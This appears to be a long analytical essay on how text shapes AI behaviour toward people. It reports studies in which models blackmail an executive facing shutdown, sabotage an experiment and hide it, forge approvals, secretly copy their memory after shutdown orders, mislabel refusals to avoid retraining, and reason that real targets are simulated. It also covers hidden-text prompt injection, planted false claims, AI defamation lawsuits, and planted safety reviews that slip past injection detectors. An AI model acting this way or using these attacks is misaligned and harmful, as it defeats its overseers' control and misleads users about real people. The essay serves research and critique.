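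A harder objection is that the models were role-playing. An AI that reads about its own destruction and then finds a guilty secret is in a familiar plot, in which the next step is blackmail. Anthropic later came close to agreeing in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that Claude 4 had treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as its training texts would suggest. Nearly all of its safety training had consisted of chats without tools. That gave it little guidance on how to behave as an agent with access to email, so it fell back on what it had learned about AIs from fiction.

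The researchers tested this in two ways. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, although the rate was still high with its own name. The researchers also trained a model on 14 million tokens of invented stories about AIs that behave well. Misbehaviour fell significantly, even though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Training on a larger collection, which added documents about Claude's constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

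These results also bear on the suspicion that Bing Chat's threats followed a script from its training data, because Anthropic changed its own model's behaviour by adding new stories. They don't quite prove that science fiction caused the blackmail, since the new stories may just have taught better conduct.

If the role-play explanation is right, it affects how to fix the behavior more than how dangerous the behavior is, because an agent that mistakes a real mailbox for part of a story still sends real emails. The explanation would also mean that text about a model can do harm by resembling the start of a familiar plot, whether or not the model has anything like a wish to survive.

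### What happened with later models

Anthropic first tried to train the behaviour away directly. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined similar temptations, but its average rate of misbehaviour across three scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the assistant also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%. Conversations in which Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma worked as well as practice scenarios with 28 times as much text.

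Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were the only released models trained on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Its near-zero rate is therefore poor evidence of how it would treat a named person in another setting.

A small open model may have a low blackmail rate because it never connected the affair with the shutdown. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) reran the blackmail scenario with an inbox of 11 emails, and Qwen3-8B blackmailed someone in 1 of 400 samples. With so few cases, a researcher can hardly measure which emails make blackmail more or less likely.

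Blackmail rates from different studies aren't always comparable, because researchers define blackmail differently. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) counts an implied threat to reveal the executive's affair as blackmail. *Thought Branches* (2025) separates veiled threats from explicit ones and classes telling the executive's spouse as whistleblowing. A veiled threat would therefore raise the blackmail rate in the first study but not the explicit blackmail rate in the second.

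*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), the sequel to the original study, reports new scenarios run 20 times per model on systems from six companies. In one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro works as a research agent and reads old Slack messages about itself. It learns that it has objected to the next experiment, which would remove a model's internal representations of introspection, and that the project lead, Maya, has restricted its right to post. Gemini pieced together its grievance from the files, since none of these events had happened to it in that session.

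Gemini interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11. In the main example, it replaced the experiment's data with zeros, reported a success to Maya and admitted what it had done only when she asked pointed questions. Other models also intervened, with Claude Opus 4.6 doing so most often, in 13 of 20 runs, but they nearly always told the team. The published rates compare different models on one scenario, so they don't isolate the effect of the messages about Gemini, which would require runs without those messages.

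In two other transcripts, a person is more directly an obstacle to the agent. In a simulated security job, Gemini read about a coming review that might restrict its autonomy. It then deployed unauthorised changes and forged approval from Priya, who had given it the job. The other scenario was inspired by MJ Rathbun. When the operator asked the agent to wind down its work, Gemini copied its memory files to a public site. When told to remove the copy, it secretly made another. Because this scenario tests the response to a shutdown, we can't use it to determine why the real agent attacked Shambaugh.

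Lynch and colleagues warn against using these rates to rank models. They searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios while testing particular models, so a low rate may only mean that nobody had found a version in which that model fails.

### One sentence about future training

The same report includes a cleaner experiment, in which a model works as an automated grader. It reads a transcript in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuses an instruction on ethical grounds, and must label whether Claude complied. The correct label is "non-compliant". The researchers kept the transcripts fixed and varied the prompt's description of how the grader's own developer would use the label.

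Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview gave refusals the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls when the prompt said that the correct label, "non-compliant", would train future models not to make such refusals. It was wrong in 27.8% of calls when that sentence was removed, and in 16.7% when the prompt said instead that the wrong label would discourage refusals. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3% when the consequence was reversed in this way. Some of the reasoning referred explicitly to the model itself, and in one case Opus 4.8 described the correct label as "training future versions of me to avoid doing what I just did".

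Models from other companies had much lower error rates in the first condition, from 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4% for Kimi K2.6. But all 18 transcripts showed refusals over AI welfare or surveillance, and Claude models tend to approve of such refusals, so the test was harder for Claude models. Under a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell to 6.7%, largely because the model stopped giving a usable label in about three-quarters of calls.

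This experiment is the best evidence here that text about a model's own prospects can change its judgement, because the researchers changed little else. However, the grader was judging another model. We don't know whether it would be equally unfair to a journalist whose article called for the grader to be retrained, but the experiment would be easy to adapt to test this.

### When the model suspects a test

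All these studies assume that a model treats an invented office roughly as it would a real one, which is getting harder to defend. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its thoughts. In the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than expected.

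A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that possibility. Anthropic audited Mythos 5.2 with tools that read the model's internal activity, and it linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, readers can't correct the test results for that effect.

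One experiment directly measured how suspicion of being tested affects blackmail. Lynch and colleagues report that when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Suspicion therefore partly explains the 0% rate. The model still refrained in about 93% of runs, which suggests that suspicion wasn't the main thing holding it back. However, this is one of the two models that had practised on similar scenarios.

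Telling a model that the scenario is real may not reveal much. Sutradhar and Roger trained a larger open model, Qwen3.6-27B, to believe statements in its prompt. When they told it the scenario was real, they saw no clear difference in blackmail.

Suspecting that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse. During one of the UK institute's security tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software used by real people who had nothing to do with the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve the code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the episode in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.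 It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

For this reason, they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says it suspects a simulation. That seems right, because a model that can wrongly conclude that a real developer is fictional could make the same mistake about Kyle Johnson or Scott Shambaugh. Good behaviour in a staged office is weaker evidence. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or recognition of the test.

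### From private mailboxes to the open web

Web search gives a model another way to find out that it is being tested. In 2026 Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* reports 11 cases in which the answer came from the test's own materials. Most involved ordinary leaks, such as papers and blog posts that contained the answers. In two, the model suspected that it was being tested, worked out which test it was and recovered the answers from published files. According to The Decoder, the unusual structure of the question first made the model suspicious.

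The effect on the score was tiny. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions, the model still got eight right, and its overall result fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. But the case shows that a model can look for text about its own situation, find it on the public web and change its approach in response. No person was involved, so it doesn't show how the model would treat a critic.

News coverage of the mailbox study's plot since June 2025 creates a problem for repeating the study with a search tool, because an agent that searched for the details could find out how the story is supposed to end. Newer models may already know this from training. Kutasov and colleagues could rule out such knowledge from training for Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic had finished their pretraining (the initial training on large text collections) before it published the study.

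No published experiment appears to have varied the content of web pages about a model and measured how the model then treats the people who wrote them or appear in them. The blackmail studies used private mailboxes, and web pages could have a weaker or stronger effect. An email from an executive about a shutdown this afternoon is urgent and comes from someone with the power to carry it out. A news article about a chatbot's past failures usually calls for no action, and other search results may contradict it. But an article that quotes the chatbot's earlier insults may lead it to produce more.

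## Tests on live products and court records about real people

In early 2023 Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, had a two-hour conversation with Bing Chat in which the chatbot said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. His article about it went viral, and Microsoft soon restricted the chatbot. Over the following months, readers sent Roose screenshots of other chatbots giving strangely hostile answers about him. In 2024 he tried to change those answers by adding hidden text to his own website.

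### Kevin Roose and the hidden text

The hostile answers came from several companies' products. Google's Gemini wrote that Roose's "focus on sensationalism can sometimes overshadow deeper analysis". When a user asked Meta's Llama 3 how it felt about Roose, it replied with a rant of several paragraphs that ended "I hate Kevin Roose". According to the Longreads excerpt of Roose's article, Llama 3 had no connection to Bing and came out more than a year after the Bing conversation.

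Roose theorised that AI companies had trained new models on the many stories about his conversation, and that the models "learned to associate my name with the demise of a prominent chatbot". Some of the researchers he consulted had worked on Bing, and they found this plausible. The computer scientist Mark Riedl, quoted in The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot’s Mind?* (2024), said that text a model memorises from the internet becomes "memorialized in the language model".

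Llama 3's rant probably came from its training. The stories were old enough for Meta to have trained on them, and there are no reports that the model searched the web for its answer. However, no one has identified which training documents, if any, caused it.

Roose tested retrieval by adding invisible white text and coded instructions to his website that told AI models to portray him favourably. The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled* reports that chatbots began to praise him within days and left out the earlier negative coverage unless a user asked for it. The hidden text also said he had won a Nobel Peace Prize "for building orphanages on the moon". ChatGPT mentioned the prize but described it as humorous and untrue.

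No one else had credited Roose with the prize, so ChatGPT almost certainly got it from his site, and the text was too new to have plausibly come from training. This is good evidence that text hidden from human visitors reached the model. It is also evidence that the model didn't treat everything it read as true, though most lies about real people are harder to spot than an orphanage on the moon.

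The evidence that the hidden text improved Roose's reputation is weaker. He wrote that he couldn't rule out coincidence, and he had no control, such as tracking answers about another journalist who had changed nothing or removing the text to see whether the praise stopped. An update to the chatbots or ordinary variation between answers could therefore explain the change. His text also combined flattering statements with instructions, so even if it did improve the answers, we couldn't tell whether the statements or the instructions were responsible.

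### Grudge, repetition or gossip

Roose wrote that the models "saw me as a threat". The web developer Bjarnason ridicules this in *The LLM honeymoon phase is about to end*. He argues that a chatbot is a statistical model of the internet, and that when it "says" it hates Kevin Roose, this only means that dislike is the most common response to his name online.

This account has the advantage of not assuming a grudge, but Bjarnason doesn't tally what people wrote about Roose. It also applies more to training than to retrieval, where a few hidden lines can have much more influence. Bjarnason thought individuals couldn't use the ordinary methods of influencing chatbots because these required enormous volumes of authoritative writing, but a BBC reporter later influenced chatbots with one page.

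The philosophers Krueger and Osler (2025) disagree with Bjarnason in *AI Gossip* about where the criticism of Roose came from. As far as they know, the chatbots themselves came up with the charges that he manipulated Sydney and was prone to sensationalism, and human commentators weren't making them. Krueger and Osler don't report searching the web or any training data for these charges, and Bjarnason didn't check either.

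A third explanation lies between these two. A model could have learned from many articles that a chatbot was restricted after Roose's reporting, without having read any attacks on him. Asking how it "feels" then prompts it to answer as a chatbot with feelings, and resentment fits that role, much as blackmail may have fitted the plot in Anthropic's mailbox study. This would be fairly easy to test, because anyone can download Llama 3. A researcher could ask it the same question about 50 technology reporters, including some others who wrote about Sydney, and then ask again with "What has this person written" in place of "How do you feel about".

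Krueger and Osler focus more on what to call the result than on its cause. They define gossip as a relationship between a speaker, a hearer and an absent subject. The information must be "juicy", meaning that it isn't common knowledge and usually concerns the violation of a norm. Gossip may be true or false, and it feels intimate, as if the speaker had chosen it for the hearer. The answers about Roose seem to fit this definition, since he wasn't part of the conversation and they moved from his job and employer to unsupported criticism of his character.

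Krueger and Osler argue that a chatbot's answer can feel like a confidence to the person who receives it, because companies design chatbots to feel personal, with a chatty tone and a memory of earlier conversations. This is their reply to the objection that a chatbot has no motive to gossip and would tell anyone the same thing. They agree that chatbots aren't conscious and lack the emotional investment of human gossips.

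The definition excludes celebrity gossip, and by 2024 Roose was something of a public figure. Krueger and Osler also describe gossip passing from one chatbot to another, but in Roose's theory it spread through news stories, most of them presumably written by people.

Their account does identify a practical problem, which is that people rarely hear what others say about them behind their backs. Roose learned of the hostile answers only because friends and readers sent him screenshots, and someone without a readership might never find out about such answers.

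### Thomas Germain's hot dog championship

In February 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested a planted claim that was silly but not impossible. Lily Ray, a search engine optimisation specialist, had told him that people could manipulate AI answers just by publishing a blog post. Germain told Pierre-Louis in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he wrote an article titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his personal website, which gets little traffic. He ranked himself first, above some invented reporters and some real ones who had given permission.

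The article took about 20 minutes to write. It credited Germain with eating 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. By his account, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were all repeating the claim within 24 hours.

Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the false claim in Germain's article. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) credits Claude with resisting the fraud, while Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* says Claude may just have been slower to pick up the page. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing whether Claude's search returned the article, since Claude could not have rejected a claim it never retrieved.

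Gizmodo attributes the trick to companies scraping the web and feeding it into their models without vetting. The speed suggests retrieval instead. Gizmodo also noticed that Google's data showed practically no searches for the topic. Germain's page therefore had little or no competition, which probably made the trick much easier.

#### After the publicity

When Gizmodo repeated the question after the BBC story, Google's overview answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. After some prompting, it mentioned a "misinformation case" and attributed it to "a recent study", but did not name Germain or link to his page or the BBC. ChatGPT first gave a hypothetical ranking with the journalist Kara Swisher at the top. When Gizmodo asked for real information, it named Germain, linked to his page and dismissed the claim as misleading or humorous.

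Gizmodo took this to mean that the companies had noticed the hoax. They may have, but the same change could have happened without the companies fixing anything, because a search on the subject could now return articles explaining the hoax. An anonymous comment on Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) fits this second explanation, though a single unverified comment is weak evidence. The commenter pasted a Grok answer that called Germain the "reigning (and self-proclaimed) champion" and then described his article as deliberately fake.

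Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to take the title with an article that ranked her first. Germain couldn't remember whether she had asked Google or ChatGPT, but the answer still named him as champion. He suspected that his claim had an advantage because the BBC and several blogs had repeated it, even though the BBC article said it was false.

If he is right, a correction can strengthen the false claim it corrects, at least when a system counts mentions regardless of their content. But Notopoulos's page was on a different site from his and had a different date and wording, and the companies may have changed their products after the BBC story. Her failure is also hard to reconcile with Gizmodo's finding that Google no longer named him, unless she used a different product, asked a different question or ran her test on a different day.

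Germain had planted a second article, about traffic police officers who excel at hula-hooping. When Pierre-Louis searched for them during the interview, Google's overview still presented the invented officers as real, including a sergeant in Portland who supposedly directed traffic with hoops. Whatever had changed the answers about hot dogs had not fixed the problem in general.

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about the problem and were working on it. He and Gizmodo also found answers about health products and retirement investments that drew on companies' promotional material, so the problem wasn't limited to his prank.

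Germain's claim was flattering, harmless and about himself, so his test doesn't show that a chatbot would as readily repeat an accusation of fraud, or a lie about someone with thousands of pages of reliable coverage. Controlled experiments can measure such differences by testing many claims many times. Most people have very little written about them online, so a new page falsely accusing a private person might have as little competition as Germain's hot dog claim did.

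### Errors that nobody planted

A chatbot can give a false answer about a person even when the web pages about them are accurate. Microsoft's Copilot accused Martin Bernklau, a court reporter, of crimes he had covered, according to The Decoder. His articles presumably put his name close to descriptions of those crimes, and the chatbot confused him with the defendants.

A regional court in Munich examined a similar mix-up in a case against Google (LG München I, 2026). The plaintiffs were two related publishing companies, one of which runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24. When a user typed the shop's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam". In January 2026, the AI Overview for that search began with "Yes". One version described the business as known for dubious practices, and another described signs of scams.

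The overviews associated the publishers with unrelated companies that had a bad reputation. They contained accusations that the publishers lured customers into subscriptions, and one version described bills for services such as business listings, based on telephone calls that had never taken place. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about another company, and the warning did not mention the publishers. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious companies.

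The crucial error apparently arose when Google's model combined its sources. Some of the lesser accusations may have had a basis in customer reviews. Google submitted reviews and forum posts complaining about unfulfilled subscriptions and poor customer service. The court replied that anonymous reviews don't prove that their claims are true, and that these didn't mention customers subscribing unknowingly.

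The publishers' lawyers complained by email on 2 February. Google answered that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyers used its online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar overview, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The earlier overviews had confused the publishers with a dubious company, and later ones warned readers not to confuse the two.

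#### What the Munich court decided

On 28 May the court issued a preliminary injunction against most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It held that the overviews were Google's own content, because their wording and organisation were their own and they included claims that appeared in none of the sources. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* emphasises another of the court's reasons, which was that the publishers couldn't have sued the owners of the linked websites, because those owners had never made the false connection. The publishers might therefore have had nobody to sue if Google weren't responsible.

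Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI answers blindly and can check the links. The court disagreed, saying the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. It also said Google could have compared the overview with its sources but hadn't done so, even after the complaints.

Two of the publishers' requests failed. The publishers hadn't shown that an alleged connection with a debt collector was false, and another statement they objected to didn't appear in either overview.

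This ruling was interim, so the publishers only had to make their account credible. They did so with a sworn statement that they had no ties to the other companies, and Google offered no substantial evidence against it. So (2026) reported in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google called the problem "specific and narrow errors" and planned to appeal.

Other German courts have been more favourable to Google. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Grünecker, describes a Berlin decision from four days later, which held that users understand such answers as summaries of other people's websites. That case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so it doesn't directly contradict the Munich ruling on false statements. PPC Land also describes a Frankfurt decision from September 2025, which accepted that a false overview could be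 unlawful but dismissed the case because the overview was not false.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck is an American activist known for campaigns against corporate diversity programmes. In *Complaint*, Starbuck (2025) accuses Google of spreading "radioactive lies" about him through its AI products for nearly two years. Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court allowed the lawsuit to proceed on 24 July 2026.

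Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists 22 alleged outputs dated between 14 August and 17 October 2025. They include accusations of sexual assault, criminal convictions, abusing an ex-wife who doesn't exist and taking part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Starbuck alleges that all of them are false, and Google has not argued that any are true. The list gives the date of each output but not the question that produced it.

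Starbuck alleges that the sources cited for these claims were also fabricated. If so, most of the errors are inventions, and there is no page he could ask anyone to correct. The Capitol claim may have a different origin. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026) notes that he had sued Meta six months earlier over the same false claim by its chatbot, then dropped the case. By August 2025, news stories about that lawsuit had mentioned him alongside the Capitol attack. A model could have garbled one of them, or both companies' models could have learned a similar error in training, but the public record doesn't show whether either happened.

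Starbuck complained publicly in December 2023 that Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, had falsely linked him to a white supremacist. He cites those answers as evidence that Google knew about the problem long before the 22 outputs. He isn't suing over Bard's answers, though Claims Journal describes the case as one about Bard. He also sent Google's legal department two letters shortly before the first of the 22 outputs, but the judge had not seen what the letters said.

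Google's knowledge matters because US law requires a public figure to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. At this stage Adams had to accept Starbuck's factual allegations as true and ask only whether he could conceivably win, so she didn't find that Google had acted with actual malice.

This explains how the AI's alleged statements about itself survived as evidence. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI admitted giving 2,843,917 users false information about him and having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a chatbot that, by his own account, constantly made things up. Adams replied that it was at least possible that the AI tracked its users and understood its own design.

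These admissions are very weak evidence of what happened. A chatbot doesn't ordinarily have the records of millions of other people's conversations in its context, and it can invent a precise number as easily as a criminal conviction. Google's logs would be much better evidence, and Starbuck may be able to obtain them as the case goes on.

Google also relied on *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025. Adams found the comparison premature because the Georgia court had ruled only after the parties exchanged evidence, including evidence about the warnings the user saw. Google may still win for the same reasons once its case has a similar record.

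### Keene v. Google

James Keene is an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative. The television series *Black Bird* dramatises his story. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarises the complaint he filed in a federal court in Illinois. Keene alleges that in May 2025 Google, citing Wikipedia, described him as a convict serving life without parole, and later stated that the sentence was for murdering three women. He alleges that the Wikipedia article contained neither claim.

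This looks more like a confusion of two people than pure invention. *Black Bird* is about Keene's attempt to get a confession from a prisoner suspected of several murders, so an article about the series would mention both men and a life sentence. A model could attribute the life sentence to the wrong man. No court has determined that this happened, and the citation of Wikipedia doesn't prove that the model had read the article.

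Keene says he complained to Google twice in May 2025 and again after 27 June, and that Google privately apologised for an "unknown error". He alleges that the life sentence reappeared in an AI Overview on 15 June 2026, this time with a prison location in North Carolina. He also alleges that other overviews, as late as September 2026, called him a gun dealer and a "drug-dealing kingpin". He denies having sold guns or been a kingpin.

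Google argued that its disclaimers keep ordinary users from taking an overview as fact, as the legal news service Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026). In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed, finding that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared. Like Starbuck, Keene will have to prove actual malice. He amended his complaint on 14 October, and Google had not responded when Bot Mutiny reported on it the next day. The allegations remain unproven.

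### How often, and from which text

Both American cases and the Munich case concern Google, but that doesn't mean Google's products make more errors about people than others do. Google shows its overviews to a huge number of users who never chose to consult a chatbot, so someone is more likely to notice a mistake. The cases also overrepresent people with the money and motivation to sue. A landlord might read a false accusation about an applicant and choose someone else, and the error would never appear in court records.

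To estimate a rate, researchers would need to draw names from a known population, ask the same questions about each name repeatedly and check every answer, including the correct ones. Neither journalist did this. Roose studied one person and Germain studied a handful of invented claims, and lawyers have no reason to collect correct answers.

Finding the source of an error takes different evidence. The Munich court got unusually far in tracing errors because it had the full text of the overviews and could compare it with the linked pages. But the links shown beside an answer may not match everything the model read, and Germain told Pierre-Louis that the linked page sometimes doesn't contain the information. A log of the user's question, the searches and the retrieved text would show whether a page contained the false claim. If Google kept such logs in Keene's case, they might explain how the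 claim about a life sentence returned a year later, after Google had apologised for it.

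## Experiments with false claims that contain no command

Thomas Germain's hot dog article made a false claim without giving chatbots any instructions, and several chatbots repeated it. Researchers have measured how often such claims change a model's answer, mostly using invented products and businesses. In several of these experiments, ordinary-looking claims worked about as well as commands, or better.

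### How a statement can decide an answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to recommend a tour guide, and the chatbot finds a page of reviews. In one review, a traveller claims that the best-known guide abandoned a family during a medical emergency. The model should consider safety when choosing a guide, so if it believes the review, it will rule that guide out and recommend someone else. The reviewer has then changed the recommendation without giving the model an instruction, because the model was already following the user's request.

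*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) introduced this kind of attack under the name "preference manipulation". The researchers published pages for invented cameras and asked Bing Copilot to recommend one. When a camera's page contained an attack, Bing recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as a comparable one. When the invented cameras competed with real ones from brands such as Nikon, an attack raised their recommendation rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the rate for the real cameras. The researchers told Bing to look at their own site, so the test doesn't show whether such a page would appear in an ordinary search.

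Most of these attacks were hidden instructions, but in some cases the researchers only had to greet the chatbot with "Hello Bing" and promote the product. They also tested plugins, outside tools that a model can choose between. Calling a plugin the best source of news on the internet had too little effect, but highly exaggerated claims about the plugin or its competitors worked. Nestaas and colleagues therefore warned that a good defence against prompt injection might not be enough.

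A filter that searches for commands would let through both the complaint about the tour guide and the false blog post about Jane Doe.

### Planted reviews of travel services

Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of such claims, described in *Voluntary Servitude*. They wrote 500 requests for a recommendation, 50 for each of ten travel services, including taxi drivers, surf schools, historical tours and wineries. For each service, the model received a page of reviews and listings a few thousand tokens long. A quarter of the reviews were planted to promote LocalGems, an invented company. An attack succeeded if the model named LocalGems as its main or only recommendation.

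The researchers compared three types of planted review. Safety reviews accused the established providers of endangering customers. Authority reviews claimed that an official body had endorsed LocalGems. Attribute reviews described LocalGems as better than the other providers on qualities such as a guide's knowledge.

None of the reviews addressed the model, though some contained imperatives. One safety review ended its complaint with "Choose LocalGems instead." Reviewers often write to other travellers this way, so the sentence doesn't stand out as an attack.

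| Model | Safety | Attribute | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 86.5% | 73.5% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 83.7% | 87.9% | 78.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.9% | 85.5% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 74.9% | 85.5% | 76.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.7% | 73.6% | 68.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5% | 9.3% | 4.0% |

The model mattered more than the type of review. Safety reviews succeeded almost four times as often with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as with Claude Haiku 4.5. Attribute reviews succeeded most often on four of the six models, so a claim can work without reporting a danger. Haiku was the only model on which safety reviews clearly beat both other types. Zendel and colleagues suggest that models trained to avoid harm are especially susceptible to reports of harm. Haiku's results fit that explanation, but they didn't compare versions of a model with and without that training.

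Several of these models are small or inexpensive, so the rates may not hold for the strongest current ones. Oddly, Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller DeepSeek R1 8B have identical figures in two of the three columns, which the paper doesn't explain.

The attack seems to work even when much less than a quarter of the page is planted. On a page with 120 reviews of jeep tours, it succeeded 74% of the time with four planted safety reviews and 78% with 32. Those figures combine two models. The success rate against Gemini was close to its maximum throughout, while the rate against Grok rose from 52% with four reviews to 64% with 32. Adding fake upvotes made little difference.

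### Danger and misconduct

On four of the models, Zendel and colleagues also compared safety reviews with other text in the same place on the page. Safety reviews succeeded in 60.4% of cases and injected instructions in 66.0%. Complaints that accused the established providers of ethical misconduct, without reporting a danger, succeeded in 8.2%, and reviews that only praised LocalGems succeeded in 6.8%. The difference between these last two rates could be due to chance. With no planted text, the models chose LocalGems 0.7% of the time.

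Accusations of misconduct changed the models' choices no more than harmless praise did, but reports of danger changed them a lot. The safety reviews had a larger effect than the misconduct complaints in all ten services and on all four models, by 23 to 84 percentage points. If this carries over to people, a false report that a childminder left a toddler near a pool could do more damage than a false report that the childminder cheated on taxes.

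The 8.2% and 6.8% don't come from quite the same group of models, because the test of harmless praise left out DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the most easily influenced. A more important reason for caution is that the safety reviews contained misconduct as well as danger. The researchers designed them to blame the provider's own decisions, involve victims who couldn't consent and describe a cover-up. When DeepSeek V4 Flash rejected one tour company, it cited "guide misconduct, abandonment of vulnerable clients, and company cover-ups". The misconduct complaints may have failed because they were milder or less specific. The paper prints examples of the three main types of review but no misconduct complaint, so readers can't compare their severity.

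The success rate also counts only how often models recommended LocalGems, which understates how often the accused provider lost the recommendation. In a separate run on three models and three services, the models chose LocalGems in 68.4% of answers but dismissed a legitimate provider because of the supposed danger in 90.9%. In many of the other answers, the attack failed by the paper's definition but the accused provider still lost the recommendation. There is no matching figure for accusations of misconduct, which might have led models to describe a provider less favorably without recommending LocalGems.

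When a safety attack succeeded, the model had usually dismissed a provider. This happened in 97–99% of successful safety attacks on four of the six models, and in 70–75% on the other two. In most successful attribute attacks, the model kept every provider in consideration and ranked LocalGems first. A language model classified the answers. A person who relabelled 100 of them agreed with it 90% of the time on whether an attack had succeeded, but much less often on how, so the dismissal figures are less certain than the success rates.

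### Success behind a filter

Many products screen outside text before the model sees it. To estimate how an attack would do against such a product, Zendel and colleagues multiplied two rates:

success behind the filter = success without a filter × share of planted texts that the filter lets through

Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, let through 78% of the safety reviews and 16% of the injected instructions. The results are

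60.4% × 78% = 47.1% for safety reviews

66.0% × 16% = 10.6% for injected instructions

Without a filter, instructions succeeded slightly more often than safety reviews. Behind Lakera Guard, safety reviews succeeded 4.4 times as often as instructions. A detector from ProtectAI let through every safety review and 54% of the instructions, giving success rates of 60.4% for safety reviews and about 36% for instructions. A much stricter filter would flag more genuine reviews, and Lakera Guard already flagged 8% of them.

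The multiplication is a rough estimate because it assumes the page holds only one planted text. Suppose an attacker plants four instructions and each has an independent 16% chance of getting through. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.84⁴, or about 50%. With four safety reviews, the chance is almost 100%. A detector would probably reach similar verdicts on similar texts, so these figures are too high, and the paper doesn't report how well a single surviving instruction works. Even so, the advantage of safety reviews could be well below 4.4 times. The instructions were also adapted from those of Nestaas and colleagues, which were two years old, and newer wordings might get past the detectors more often.

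### Getting the claim in front of the model

In the main experiment, the model always received the planted reviews. Zendel and colleagues also ran a test in which a retriever, the software that selects pages for the model, chose from nine or ten review pages, two of which contained planted safety reviews. The test covered taxi drivers and jeep tours, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gave the answers.

With a retriever that matches keywords, success ranged from 30% to 57%, depending on how many pages it passed on. With one that matches meaning, success was 1% when it passed on one or three pages and 31% when it passed on five. When the researchers gave the model the planted page directly, success was 98%. Success depended far more on whether the model received the planted page than on small differences in how it reacted to the page.

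A browser assistant often has no such barrier, because it reads the page the user has open. The researchers put a review page with invented tour operators on a site they controlled and asked four browser products for a recommendation, 20 times per attack. When the attack used safety reviews, Microsoft Edge with Copilot and Brave's assistant chose LocalGems in every trial, Perplexity's Comet in 60% and OpenAI's Codex browser in 20%. When it used injected instructions, Brave's assistant still chose LocalGems every time, Edge did so in 20% of trials, and Comet and the Codex browser never did.

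These results show that the attack works on products people use, but the samples are small. For Codex, chance would produce a gap of four successes against none about one time in ten. The paper also doesn't report how often Brave favoured LocalGems when the same page had no planted text, so Brave might have favoured it anyway.

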